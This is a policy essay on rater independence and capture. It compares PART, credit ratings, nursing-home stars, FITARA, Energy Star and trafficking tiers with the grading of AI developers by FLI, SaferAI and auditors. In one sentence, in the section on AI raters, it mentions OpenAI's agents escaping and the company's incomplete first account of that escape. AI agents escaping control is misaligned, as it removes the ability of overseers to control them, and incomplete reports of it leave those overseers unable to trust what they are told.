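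The successor, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives scores by topic but no overall ranking, so a government has no single number to lobby over. It adds surveys of businesses to the experts' answers and looks at public services as well as regulations. The Bank also publishes detailed data and the means to reproduce the scores, which makes an unexplained change easier to spot. But outsiders still can't see what happened to an answer before publication, and the governments being scored still own the Bank.

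### How exposed are the AI raters?

AI developers don't pay the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for their grades, but one of its founders and one of its donors have financial ties to companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI founder, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic has come first in every edition of the AI Safety Index. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015, and xAI now has an F. There is no evidence that either tie affected a grade. Both are on the public record, but a reader of the table won't know about them, so FLI should print such ties beside the grades.

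FLI's largest known gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. An organisation with that much money can offend any AI developer without endangering its finances. It may be less free to offend its donors, and donors who fear advanced AI may prefer harsh grades.

SaferAI helped with G42's safety framework, which resembles the World Bank's practice of advising governments and then scoring them. But SaferAI disclosed its role, and nobody has shown that it changed a score to please the company.

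Both raters are much more vulnerable through their evidence, most of which comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute also chose indicators for which it could find enough public evidence to tell companies apart. For example, it looks at how companies assess their models' cyber risks instead of how much they spend on security, which they rarely disclose. By choosing what to disclose, a developer can therefore influence both its score and which indicators are used. Evidence from inside OpenAI has already shown that the company's first account of its agents' escape was incomplete. AI raters are in roughly the same position as CMS when it relied on nursing homes' own staffing reports, before it had their payroll records.

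No developer has formal authority over FLI, so this is a smaller worry than at the World Bank. But individual grades are confidential, so outsiders couldn't tell if someone at FLI pressured a reviewer. Nothing suggests this has happened. A small change could be enough, though, as it was for China, because a single reviewer might be able to raise Anthropic's grade by a letter.

Auditors would have better evidence but a worse financial conflict of interest, because Illinois will let developers choose and pay them, as banks chose and paid the rating agencies. The fee can't depend on the findings, but a developer could still decline to rehire an auditor whose findings it disliked. This is only a risk for now, since the first compulsory audits are more than a year away. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of today's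 voluntary assessments when these use non-public information.

A public rater would answer to whoever appoints its head, which is already a worry at the American testing centre. Members of Congress had a reason to doubt PART's scores because the White House ran it. Neither case proves that officials altered a result.

A public body can also depend financially on the companies it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator, got 15% of its budget from one bank, Washington Mutual. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the regulator recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2003 and 2008, but didn't lower its high overall rating until 2008, the year the bank failed. The regulator's director described the bank as a "constituent". If nine AI developers shared the cost of a public rater equally, each would pay about 11%, and if they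 paid in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay much more. A compulsory fee therefore isn't enough to make a rater independent. The money should go to the treasury, and the rater's budget shouldn't shrink when a developer leaves or complains.

### Safeguards and their costs

The credit-rating case supports taking the choice of rater away from the companies being rated. Who pays matters less. Under Franken's plan, banks would still have paid for ratings but would no longer have chosen the rater. Illinois could similarly let developers pay a standard fee to an auditor that the state assigns from an approved list.

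Assigning auditors to developers has drawbacks. There are few qualified AI auditors, so a developer might get one that doesn't understand its systems. The people who make the assignments would become worth lobbying. And an auditor with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. Franken wanted to reward rating agencies whose ratings proved accurate. That is much harder to do for AI, because a default on a bond is easy to observe but a narrowly avoided catastrophe usually isn't. The state could instead have a second team repeat some of the audits. Repeating one in five in full would raise the total cost by about 20%.

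Any such law also needs to set a date after which developers can no longer choose their own auditors. The SEC could let Franken's idea lapse because the existing arrangement continued as long as the agency did nothing. With a fixed date, developers would gain nothing from delay, but an unprepared state might reach that date with no auditors to assign.

The nursing-home star ratings support basing grades on records that a company keeps for other purposes and would find hard to falsify. For AI developers, these could include computing bills, security logs and the original, dated results of safety tests. A missing record should lower the grade, as it did for the nursing homes. FLI and SaferAI can't demand such records, so getting them would require either an auditor or a law. Lowering grades for missing records would also punish some companies for reasonable secrecy, unless an inspector could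 see the records privately.

The Doing Business case supports several protections against pressure from above. A rater could fix its grades on a set date, then publish every later change with the reason and the name of whoever asked for it. This would take little effort, though reviewers may be less candid if they know others will read their exchanges. A rater could also refuse to advise the organisations it rates. That would have a bigger downside in a field this small, because SaferAI and the companies it works with probably learn a lot from each other. Dropping the overall grade, as the World Bank did, removes the main target for lobbying, but also the number that journalists are most likely to report.

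Having several raters helps only if they depend on different people. Investors had three big credit-rating agencies, but all three relied on fees from the banks. FLI relies on donors, an auditor would rely on fees, and a public rater would rely on a legislature, so a developer would struggle to influence all of them in the same way. FLI and SaferAI already do what the SEC hoped unsolicited raters would do, because someone other than the developers they rate pays them. However, a developer with four grades can still engage in ratings shopping by advertising the best one. A public page listing every current grade for each developer, along with each rater's funders, would make that harder.

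## Why Congress ignored the White House's programme ratings

Safeguards against capture achieve little if the people with power over those being rated ignore the rating. The Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) had this problem. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the US president's budget, used it to rate federal programmes from 2002 until the end of George W. Bush's presidency. Congress decides how much money those programmes get, and it mostly ignored the ratings.

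Presidents and Congress had been trying for about 50 years to connect spending with results. A 1993 law, the Government Performance and Results Act, already required agencies to set goals, consult Congress about them and report on progress. The Bush administration thought the law hadn't met its objectives, and it wanted a verdict on each programme that it could use when writing the budget.

### How PART worked

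OMB's budget examiners and agency staff filled in a questionnaire for each programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bush Administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART)*, there were seven versions for different kinds of programme, such as loans, research and grants to states. Each had about 30 questions in four sections. A section's score was the percentage of "yes" answers. In the results section, examiners could also answer "large extent" or "small extent".

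The last two columns here show an invented programme.

| Section | Weight | What examiners asked about | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | 20% | Whether the purpose is clear and the design makes sense | 100 | 20 |
| Strategic planning | 10% | Whether the annual and long-term goals are good ones | 80 | 8 |
| Management | 20% | Financial oversight and efforts to improve | 60 | 12 |
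| Results | 50% | Whether the programme is meeting its goals | 40 | 20 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **60** |

A programme was "effective" if it scored at least 85, "moderately effective" from 70 to 84, "adequate" from 50 to 69, and "ineffective" below 50. The invented programme is therefore "adequate". Results counted for half of the 100 points, so a programme with full marks on the other three sections could score zero on results and still be "adequate".

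OMB gave a fifth rating, "results not demonstrated", to programmes that had no acceptable performance measures or hadn't yet collected the data, regardless of their total scores. Those scores ranged from very high to very low.

OMB was fairly open about the ratings. It published the four section scores for each programme, along with a worksheet showing the examiner's answer to each question. It didn't publish the total, because it thought a difference of a few points meant nothing, though anyone could calculate it from the section scores and their weights. It also dropped a draft question about whether a programme was a proper job for the federal government, since the answer depended too much on political philosophy.

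The remaining questions still left plenty of room for opinion, because examiners had to decide whether a programme had "major flaws" or had made "adequate" progress. If the agency disagreed with the examiner, they settled the dispute like a budget appeal, so OMB's political appointees and the White House made the final decision.

### What the ratings changed inside government

OMB rated 234 programmes in the first year, and by 2005 it had rated 794, which made up about 80% of the federal budget. The shares in this table come from McMurtry (2006), in *Federal Program Performance Review*. The last column shows average changes in the president's 2005 budget proposal, as calculated by the Performance Institute, a company that broadly supported Bush's management reforms.

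| Rating | Share of programmes, 2002 | Share of programmes, 2005 | Average funding change proposed for 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 6% | 15% | +7.2% |
| Moderately effective | 24% | 29% | +8.3% |
| Adequate | 15% | 28% | -1.6% |
| Ineffective | 5% | 4% | -37.7% |
| Results not demonstrated | 50% | 24% | -3.7% |

The fall in "results not demonstrated" ratings suggests that agencies responded to PART. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2005) reports that 86% of the programmes OMB reassessed after giving them this rating were then rated adequate or better. But a programme could lose the rating by finding a good measure and collecting data, without serving anyone better. Most of OMB's recommendations were about measures and data, and agencies hadn't fully carried out the majority of them by February 2005. GAO found little evidence at that point that PART had improved outcomes.

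Some officials did find PART useful. Staff at the Small Business Administration said it helped them move away from "analysis by anecdote" and think about what their loans did for businesses, instead of counting the loans. Labor Department officials thought that without it they might never have got the money to evaluate a youth programme. But PART required a great deal of work from both OMB and the agencies, and the workload didn't fall much as people got used to the questionnaire.

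Low scores didn't automatically lead to cuts. A compensation programme for veterans and a programme that helped states with the cost of jailing immigrants both scored 15 out of 100. The president proposed a 16% funding increase for the first and no funding for the second.

Gilmour and Lewis (2005), in *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, tried to separate the influence of the scores from that of politics. If the White House disliked a programme, it might both give it a low score and propose a cut, and the score would seem to have caused the cut. They studied the 2005 budget proposals for two groups of programmes, 223 that OMB had first rated the year before and 176 that were new to PART. They controlled for the type of programme and for signs of its politics, such as whether it belonged to a department associated with the Democrats or began when Democrats controlled both Congress and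 the presidency.

A score ten points higher was associated with a proposed budget about 4 to 5% higher. Changes in scores were also linked to proposed budgets. This is better evidence that the scores had an effect, because a programme's politics rarely change in a year but its score can. It isn't conclusive, because OMB officials told the researchers that most reassessments were done at the programmes' request, and programmes the White House favoured may have been more likely to ask. Together, the scores and the other factors explained only 13 to 27% of the variation in proposed budgets.

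Results affected proposed funding less than the weights suggest. When Gilmour and Lewis looked at the four sections separately, an extra ten points for purpose and design went with almost 6% more proposed funding in the newly rated group, while an extra ten points for results went with no increase. In the older group the figures were about 3% and 2%. The researchers suspect that OMB relied on purpose and design because so many programmes had no good measures of results, though their tests of this idea produced mixed evidence. AI raters could easily do the same, since they have far better evidence about a developer's documents than about the effects of those documents.

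Programme size mattered as well. In the older group, ten extra points were associated with about 13% more for programmes under $75 million and less than 1% more for those over $500 million. In the newer group, the differences were too small to be sure of. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (2004), a study of the previous year's proposals, also found a clear link only for small programmes. OMB could propose to end a small programme with little opposition, but large ones had too many defenders.

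The evidence of political bias is mixed. In earlier work on the 2004 proposals, Gilmour and Lewis found that politics seemed to affect the budgets, and that scores mattered more for programmes in traditionally Democratic departments. Neither finding held for 2005, but Gilmour and Lewis think their measures of a programme's politics may have been too crude to detect an effect.

### A president's rating of Congress's programmes

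GAO interviewed staff of both parties on the House and Senate committees responsible for four agencies about how they used the ratings. Most of them didn't use PART.

One explanation is that OMB, the president's own budget office, produced the ratings. Several of the staff doubted that it could be neutral, and a couple said they would trust only an assessment that an independent body had carried out or checked. OMB Watch (2006), a non-profit that monitored OMB, told a Senate hearing that PART shifted power to the White House in an area that the Constitution gives to Congress. OMB Watch also reported that, at another hearing, GAO's head, David Walker, wanted a less partisan process in which an organisation such as GAO would have a role alongside OMB.

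Members of Congress who ignored the ratings were defending Congress's control of spending, which members of either party have reason to do. Party rivalry can't explain much of their distrust, because the president was a Republican and his party controlled both houses from 2003 to 2006.

OMB tried to win committees over. It sent them summaries of the ratings, offered briefings, and recorded about 21 meetings with Congress between February and June 2005. But OMB's senior officials told GAO these efforts were mostly meant to explain PART or report its results. Most committee staff said OMB generally hadn't involved them in the process, and some who had given OMB their views on PART saw no sign that it had considered those views. Most said they would be more likely to use the ratings if OMB consulted them early about which programmes to assess, when, and on what evidence.

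PART was part of the budget process, which gave agencies a good reason to take it seriously but made early consultation difficult, even with the legislators who would decide the budget. The president's budget is confidential until it goes to Congress, so agencies sometimes couldn't discuss new goals with legislators or anyone outside government while OMB was settling them. Some had to present the goals afterwards to people who disagreed with them but had no choice.

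In January 2005 Todd Platts, a Republican congressman, introduced H.R. 185, a bill that would have required OMB to review each programme at least once every five years, as far as practicable, whoever was president. The House Government Reform Committee approved it by 19 votes to 14 that March. The committee had approved a very similar bill by voice vote the year before.

Much of the argument was about who would control the reviews. Edolphus Towns, a Democrat, wanted OMB to publish its draft goals and criteria for formal public comment, and wanted the reviews to end in 2013 unless Congress renewed them. His amendments lost by 16 votes to 15. Henry Waxman, another Democrat, proposed that agencies carry out the reviews instead of OMB. This would have removed the White House's bias but let agencies grade themselves, and it lost by 17 votes to 15.

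Supporters of the bill said the reviews would help Congress supervise agencies and make better spending decisions. Opponents objected that OMB would set the goals for programmes that Congress had created, without having to involve Congress. They wrote that Congress shouldn't let OMB "effectively overrule" it. Towns's proposal, which fell one vote short, would have given outsiders a formal chance to comment but not a veto.

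The bill never became law. Even if it had, it wouldn't have fully protected PART, because it required reviews but not PART's questionnaire. A later president could have complied by using easier questions.

### Disputed goals

Agencies and legislators also disagreed with OMB about what some programmes were for, and a neutral rater would have faced the same disputes. For example, when OMB assessed a programme that helped US states vaccinate people, one of the annual measures was the number of polio cases worldwide. Health officials pointed out that the programme worked only inside the United States, and OMB eventually said it would track polio under a different programme.

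Job Corps, which trains young people for work, let them stay for up to two years because studies suggested that finishing their education led to higher wages. OMB judged the programme by its cost per participant, which made long stays look wasteful. The Labor Department proposed using cost per day instead, but OMB refused. That measure is flawed too, because a programme can lower its cost per day just by keeping people longer. Comparing the full cost with participants' later earnings would be fairer, but the earnings data take years to collect.

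OMB sometimes compromised. It agreed not to judge foster care by how efficiently children moved through the system, because hurrying them out could put them in danger. It accepted a measure of administrative efficiency instead. But agencies had to negotiate such exceptions one by one. Witnesses at a 2004 House hearing complained that OMB let some environmental research programmes count their activities while it demanded proof of outcomes from similar ones.

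An agency official quoted by OMB Watch compared PART to blaming a baseball pitcher for not kicking enough field goals. Mistral made a similar complaint about the AI Safety Index. A rater can't settle such a dispute by collecting more data, because the two sides disagree about which data matter. The 1993 law addressed this problem by requiring agencies to consult Congress and other interested groups about their plans. GAO warned in 2004 that OMB was sometimes replacing the goals from that process with its own.

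### Weak evidence, and how people read it

Some committee staff didn't believe the ratings. OMB called a programme that trained health workers "ineffective", but staff said OMB would have made a stronger case by showing that the programme failed to place people in areas short of health care. According to the worksheet, the agency had never done the necessary evaluations. The one-page summary didn't make this clear, and staff rarely consulted the worksheets because they found the website slow and hard to use. OMB also called a farm loan programme "moderately effective", which puzzled staff who knew that the agency had written off many of its loans.

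GAO compared 28 programmes in nine groups of similar ones and found that OMB's examiners also weren't fully consistent with one another about which measures they would accept. GAO thought some inconsistency was hard to avoid when a yes-or-no questionnaire has to fit programmes with several purposes.

The verdict "results not demonstrated" should have made the gaps in the evidence obvious. GAO said readers should take it to mean that nobody knew whether the programme worked. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator and one of PART's strongest supporters, rejected this reading. In *Autopilot Budgeting* (Coburn 2006), his statement to the June hearing, he called the verdict a "red flag" for programmes so badly designed that nobody could hold them to account.

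Coburn also added the programmes with undemonstrated results to the "ineffective" ones and said that almost a third of the programmes OMB had rated were failing or couldn't show results. He took a third of the $1.5 trillion that all the rated programmes cost and got $500 billion. Later in the same statement he gave the actual budget of the two groups as $152 billion, about a tenth of the total. Most of that was probably for programmes OMB hadn't found ineffective, since programmes with undemonstrated results outnumbered ineffective ones six to one.

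AI raters should expect similar treatment if they write "not enough evidence" beside a developer's name. That label is more honest than an invented grade, but campaigners will probably count it as a failure, so the rater would need to say plainly that it isn't one.

### Little use to a legislator

Members of Congress usually have to decide how much to give a particular project, and a rating of "adequate" doesn't help much with that. Committee staff told GAO that OMB sometimes gave a group of loosely related projects a single rating, which staff couldn't use to choose between the projects. PART concentrated on outcomes, but staff also wanted to know how many people a programme served and what each unit of service cost, because those figures show what more money would buy.

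Congress could also ignore the ratings without consequence. Coburn blamed his colleagues and himself. "We're lazy," he said at the hearing, according to Nextgov's *Congress hears debate on PART's value* (2006). He also accused members of protecting their favourite programmes, which is plausible because voters can see a programme's spending in their district much more easily than its results.

Better evidence wouldn't always have persuaded Congress to follow the ratings. Even Start, a literacy programme for poor families, scored 29 out of 100, and the Education Department's own studies had found no measurable difference between families in the programme and those outside it. In 2006 House appropriators, the members who write spending bills, still gave it $70 million. Coburn had also proposed ending a technology grant programme that was criticised in its PART review, but the Senate rejected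 his proposal by 68 to 29.

Legislators did use the ratings when it suited them. In one report, the House Appropriations Committee praised the State Department's exchange programmes for scoring 98% and 97%. In another, it evidently thought oil and gas research deserved better than its poor score, and asked the Energy Department for a plan that would "better reflect the successes of these programs".

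PART had more influence when the president based a proposal on its ratings and Congress had to respond. In 2005 the administration asked to merge 18 community development programmes into one, partly because of their low scores. Several committees held hearings. The appropriators refused to move the largest programme to another department, but the House cut its main grants by $250 million and the Senate by $347 million. The scores had at least become part of the debate, though GAO doesn't claim that they caused the cuts.

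### The attempt to restrict PART

In June 2006 House appropriators went further than ignoring PART and added a clause to the spending bill for the Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education. The clause barred those departments from using the bill's money for a PART study unless the appropriations committees of both houses had approved the spending, the study, the data and the method, including the weights given to PART's four sections.

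Fraser and Muccio (2006), in *House Appropriators' PART Prohibition Perpetuates Wasteful Spending*, argued that the committee was hiding its programmes from scrutiny. They work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that favours smaller government. In their view, PART was the only tool that assessed performance across the whole federal budget, and taxpayers deserved to know which programmes failed. The president had proposed ending 56 programmes in the three departments and cutting 13 more, but the appropriators ignored him. For example, the spending bill, U.S. Congress' *HR 5647* (2006), gave $310 million in state grants for safe and drug-free schools, although that programme had scored 28 and a study by the research organisation RAND had criticised its design.

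Their numbers support the suspicion that low ratings provoked the clause. About 43% of the three departments' 192 programmes were rated ineffective or had not demonstrated results, against 28% of all programmes. But Heritage called both kinds "not performing", which treats missing evidence as failure, as Coburn did. It also converted average scores into school grades that were harsher than OMB's scale. Heritage gave the Labor Department an F for an average of 58, which would be "adequate" on OMB's scale.

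OMB Watch thought Congress was right to ignore PART. Adam Hughes, its director of fiscal policy, said the questions judged programmes by standards that didn't fit their purposes, and were so subjective that they gave OMB a lot of power over the outcome. In written testimony he added that PART often made government less efficient by distracting managers and adding to their paperwork. He wanted Congress to rely on the reviews its own committees already carried out. He presented no comparison showing that those reviews were better at finding programmes that didn't work, and Coburn's main complaint was that Congress hardly did them.

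Both sides acknowledged PART's limits. Clay Johnson, who ran PART at OMB, admitted at the hearing that it was a "blunt" tool and still a work in progress. Coburn also called it blunt and said a score shouldn't be the last word on a programme. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a flawed rating was better than none, and whether the president's staff should produce it.

Coburn and Heritage both called the clause a prohibition, but its wording required permission. The year before, the same House committee had asked OMB to consult it about which programmes to rate and to get its approval for the method. This suggests that the appropriators objected to who controlled the ratings and didn't just find them useless, since they could have gone on ignoring useless ratings. But their remedy would have let the committees that funded the programmes help decide how OMB scored them, exposing PART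 to capture by Congress as well as by the White House.

The spending bill never became law. OMB continued to issue ratings, and Congress continued to make little use of them.

### What replaced PART

When President Obama took office in 2009, his administration stopped issuing PART ratings. It didn't need a vote in Congress because no law required the ratings, and the legislators who might have objected had never depended on them.

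The GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, which Obama signed in January 2011, updated the 1993 law instead of reviving PART. Large agencies must choose a few priority goals, and senior officials must review progress on them every quarter. OMB also sets goals that involve several agencies. Agencies must consult the relevant congressional committees at least every two years. Their strategic plans now follow the president's four-year term, much as H.R. 185 had proposed.

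While PART was running, GAO advised OMB to concentrate on priorities instead of assessing nearly everything, and to talk to Congress before choosing the measures. The law followed this advice, which deals with part of the dispute over goals, and it gives the system a legal basis that PART never had. President Trump's first administration kept setting priority goals under the law, so the system survived a change of party, which PART did not.

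However, the new system doesn't rate every programme and produces no verdicts for comparing programmes. Agencies propose their own priority goals and can choose ones they expect to meet. A literacy programme that doesn't work may never appear among the priorities, whereas PART at least gave Even Start a public score of 29.

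## Which designs legislators defend

Research on public disclosure and on how long government agencies last suggests that PART's quiet end was predictable. Five other American ratings provide a rough test of that research.

### Who wants the information

Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied six US disclosure policies, including company accounts, nutrition labels and factories' reports of toxic releases, to learn why some had become broader, more accurate and more widely used while others had become mere paperwork. Part of their explanation is that the organisations that must disclose bear most of the cost and are usually well organised. The people who benefit, such as patients or small investors, are scattered, and few of them will lobby for better information.

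Fung and colleagues therefore expect disclosure to last and improve under three conditions:

- Organised groups or ambitious politicians keep speaking up for the people who use the information.
- The information is simple enough to understand and to compare between organisations.
- Some of the organisations that disclose also gain from it, for example because they look better than their competitors.

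A disclosure system can stagnate when few people use it. A 1959 law makes US labour unions report their finances, but hardly anyone looks at the reports, and the system had barely improved after 40 years. In 1997 the Labor Department answered only 8,000 requests for the reports, when the law covered 13 million union members.

A 1999 proposal that hospitals publicly report serious errors never became national law. The Institute of Medicine made it in a report estimating that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. Two weeks later, half the people in a poll had heard of the report, and legislators from both parties soon introduced bills. But doctors' and hospitals' associations feared lawsuits and embarrassment, and opposed naming individual hospitals. Patients often didn't know that an error had harmed them, so few people pushed back against the associations. AI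 incident reports raise similar problems, because developers also fear lawsuits and a victim may never learn what went wrong inside the company.

Fung and colleagues based their conditions partly on the same cases that the conditions are meant to explain, so new cases are a fairer test. Their judgments can also become outdated quickly. In 2002 they judged that the crash-test ratings had improved in use, accuracy and scope, but by 2005 most cars were getting four or five stars.

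### Which agencies outlive a president

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 US agencies created after 1945. By the end of 1997, 251 had been terminated (59%, though Lewis gives 62%). He also counted an agency as terminated if it changed its name, location and functions, so many of the terminated agencies' functions continued elsewhere.

In his model, the risk that an agency is terminated at age $t$ is

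$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots},$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the basic risk at that age and each $x$ is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, $\beta$ is 0.52, which multiplies the risk by $e^{0.52} \approx 1.7$. For an agency that Congress created by statute, $\beta$ is -0.73, which roughly halves the risk. When both conditions hold, the risk is

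$$e^{0.52 - 0.73} \approx 0.81$$

times as high as when neither does. An agency with a statute is therefore slightly safer under an unfriendly president than an agency without one is under a friendly president. The risk also roughly doubles when one party controls both Congress and the White House.

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, explains why legal protections against the president help agencies survive. Congress terminates agencies whose policies it dislikes, he argues, and an agency that the president can't easily redirect stays closer to what Congress wanted.

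In this second model, a coefficient of $b$ multiplies an agency's expected lifetime by $e^b$. All else equal, agencies exempt from the White House budget office's normal review lasted about four times as long as others. Agencies required to reserve seats for both parties lasted about three times as long, and agencies whose leaders had fixed terms lasted about 1.5 times as long, though that last estimate is imprecise.

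Agencies run by a commission lasted only half as long as those with a single head. Fixed terms alone don't make up for that, since

$$e^{-0.69 + 0.43} \approx 0.77,$$

but adding party balance raises the figure to $e^{0.90} \approx 2.5$. People who want an independent commission to grade AI developers should therefore ask for seats for both parties as well as fixed terms. Such protections may be weaker than they were, though. In 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions before their terms ended, and the Supreme Court let dismissals stand while the cases continued.

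Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that an agency's risk of being ended doesn't simply fall as it gets older. They argue this is because politicians need time to learn about an agency before they end it.

Good performance may not help much either. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that missing its targets didn't put an agency at greater risk of termination. They also found that ministers tended to terminate agencies created by their predecessors, particularly when an agency got a lot of media attention. That is a problem for a public rater of AI developers, which would need media attention to influence anyone.

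Ratings seem similar enough to agencies to support a prediction. If Lewis is right about agencies, ratings that a law requires should outlast ratings that a president started, and presidents should find it hardest to end the ones they don't control.

### The technology scorecard that lost its hearings

In 2014 Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) to improve how agencies buy and manage technology. From November 2015, Congress gave 24 agencies letter grades twice a year, according to GAO's *Biannual Scorecards Have Evolved and Served as Effective Oversight Tools* (2022). A House subcommittee assigned the grades with a lot of help from GAO.

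The law didn't require a scorecard, but the committee's staff chose areas for it that represented major legislative requirements, according to the House Oversight Committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018). Agencies could therefore hardly complain, as they did about PART, that someone had invented their goals.

The subcommittee also kept the grades demanding. GAO told it in July 2022 that all 24 agencies had received an A on two of the components in 2020 and 2021. The subcommittee retired components that everyone had mastered and added new ones, which the crash-test programme took years to do. Some agencies slipped back on software licensing once they faced less scrutiny, so a later edition added a tracker for progress on old goals.

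Many people thought the scorecard worked. Carol Harris of GAO said that closing data centres and removing duplicate systems had saved more than $30 billion by 2024 (Government Executive, *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing for IT acquisition reform*, 2024). But the law also required agencies to do much of this work, and there was no ungraded group to show how much the grades contributed.

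The scorecard began under a Republican House and continued when Democrats took over in 2019. Both parties held regular hearings, the last in December 2022 (House Oversight Committee, *FITARA 15.0*, 2022). Republicans regained the House the next month, and the new subcommittee chair, Nancy Mace, didn't schedule another. In response to criticism, a committee spokesperson pointed out that the subcommittee had held a dozen other hearings on technology and related subjects in a year.

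Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a co-author of the law, then published three more editions without the committee. Federal News Network's *Connolly runs out of patience waiting for Republicans* explains that he sent agencies questions and used their answers to update the grades. An anonymous source familiar with the process complained that the grades now depended on whether Connolly's staff liked an answer instead of on public data.

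Agencies seem to have kept paying attention to the scorecard for a while. Government Executive (2024) reported that the number of agencies with an A for cloud computing rose from one to eight between the last two editions. But the category was new, and agencies may have started with the easiest improvements.

Connolly has since died, and nobody has published a scorecard since September 2024. According to MeriTalk's *Walkinshaw Eyes FITARA Revival, Major Federal IT and Cybersecurity Reforms*, his former chief of staff, Representative James Walkinshaw, wants to revive and modernise the scorecard after Democrats take both houses in January 2027. His version could also grade agencies on cybersecurity and AI adoption.

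This scorecard depended on the House majority and on one unusually persistent member. No president ended it, so Lewis's protections against presidents would have helped little.

### The label that manufacturers defended

Energy Star is a label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives to energy-efficient appliances. The programme started in 1992 without a law of its own, and Congress wrote it into law in 2005. President Trump's first administration proposed ending its funding in 2017, but Congress kept paying for it.

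The second attempt, in 2025, went further. The president's budget included no money for Energy Star, and in May the EPA drafted plans to eliminate it. By then more than 1,000 manufacturers, home builders, advocacy groups and local governments had signed a letter defending the programme (KIOS, *Energy Star has emerged stronger after Trump's EPA tried to end it*, 2026). Early in 2026 Congress set aside about $33 million for Energy Star in a spending law that Trump signed.

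Manufacturers defended the Energy Star label because it helps them sell their products. Almost 90% of Americans recognise it, and a company whose fridge doesn't qualify can still sell it without the label, so the programme creates far more beneficiaries than opponents. Critics at the Heritage Foundation argued that a private company would provide the same information if consumers valued it, as *Consumer Reports* does for other products. But *Consumer Reports* relied on government crash tests for its car ratings, so a private rater may still need public evidence.

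The victory was only partial. The Independent's *The consumer-friendly Energy Star program survived Trump. What about other efficiency efforts?* reports that the new budget is slightly higher than 2024's $32.1 million, but that funding has generally declined over the past decade. Staff losses have also slowed the certification of new products.

Congress also didn't keep control of who runs the programme. Soon after the spending law passed, the EPA and the Energy Department signed a ten-year agreement that put the Energy Department in charge. Mondaq's *DOE's Energy Star Takeover And Lawsuit Suggest Potential Shift* notes that the agreement didn't explain whether the EPA's money would move too. Freedman's *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (2026) reports that the two agencies had finalised a transition plan by September 2026. The Energy Department already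 develops the test procedures, so the move may turn out well.

A label can be popular with manufacturers and still be unreliable. In 2010 GAO's investigators submitted 20 fake products for the Energy Star label and got it for 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The government then required independent laboratories to test products. An AI safety label that most developers could earn would also have many defenders, and would need similar checks.

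### College ratings and hospital stars

Colleges and hospitals fought the Obama administration's plans to rate them publicly. Nearly every member of Congress has both in their district, often among the largest employers.

In August 2013 President Obama announced that the Education Department would rate colleges on access, cost and results by 2015. He wanted Congress to eventually tie student aid to the ratings. No law required the ratings. Colleges objected that a single system couldn't fairly compare a small religious college with a large public university, and a Republican and a Democrat introduced a House resolution against the plan. The department suggested three broad bands instead of a precise ranking, but in June 2015 it dropped the ratings.

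That September it relaunched the College Scorecard, a website with data on each college's costs, graduation rates, student debt and former students' earnings. The site has no overall grade. It survived the change of president in 2017, and the first Trump administration added figures for individual fields of study.

The data still affected some choices. *Student Responsiveness to Earnings Data in the College Scorecard* (Hurwitz and Smith, 2018) estimated that a college received about 2.4% more test scores from prospective applicants when its former students' reported earnings were 10% higher. Students at well-resourced high schools accounted for most of the effect, so the students who most needed the information may have used it least.

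In 2025 Congress passed a law with a consequence much like the one Obama wanted. It cuts off federal student loans for degree programmes whose graduates repeatedly earn less than comparable workers without the degree. Legislators wrote this test themselves and based it on a single outcome, earnings, whereas Obama had asked them to trust a rating that his department would design.

CMS, the Medicare agency that gives nursing homes star ratings, planned to publish overall star ratings for hospitals in April 2016. Hospitals saw their results beforehand and argued that the method was unfair to teaching hospitals and those with many poor patients. Sixty senators and more than 220 representatives, a majority of each house, signed letters asking for a delay.

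CMS waited three months and then published the star ratings anyway. Only 102 hospitals got five stars, and 133 got one star. CMS later postponed some updates and revised the method, and in 2021 it began comparing hospitals with others that report on a similar number of areas. Under a rule CMS adopted in 2025, hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety can get no more than four stars in 2026, and will lose a star in later years.

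A majority of Congress publicly objected to the star ratings but did not end them. Signing a letter takes a member little effort, but passing a law to stop the ratings would have taken time, and members would have had to explain why patients shouldn't see them.

CMS also had a stronger starting position than the Education Department, because the law already required it to publish hospital quality data, which the stars only summarised. The proposed college ratings threatened student aid, while the overall hospital stars didn't directly change what Medicare paid. Either difference could explain why only the stars survived.

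### The trafficking tiers and their automatic downgrade

A 2000 law requires the State Department to report every year on what other governments do about human trafficking. The report sorts countries into three tiers: Tier 1 countries meet the law's minimum standards, Tier 2 countries don't but are making significant efforts to do so, and Tier 3 countries aren't making such efforts. A watch list falls between Tiers 2 and 3. A Tier 3 country can lose some kinds of American aid, though the president can waive the penalty.

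Diplomats have a reason to leave an ally on the watch list indefinitely, so in 2008 Congress limited how long a country could stay there. After two years in a row on the list, a country must move to Tier 3 unless it has improved or gets a waiver. The law at first allowed two yearly waivers, and Congress later cut that to one. China and Russia both dropped to Tier 3 in 2013, when their time ran out. A department that wanted good relations with either country could say the law had left it no choice.

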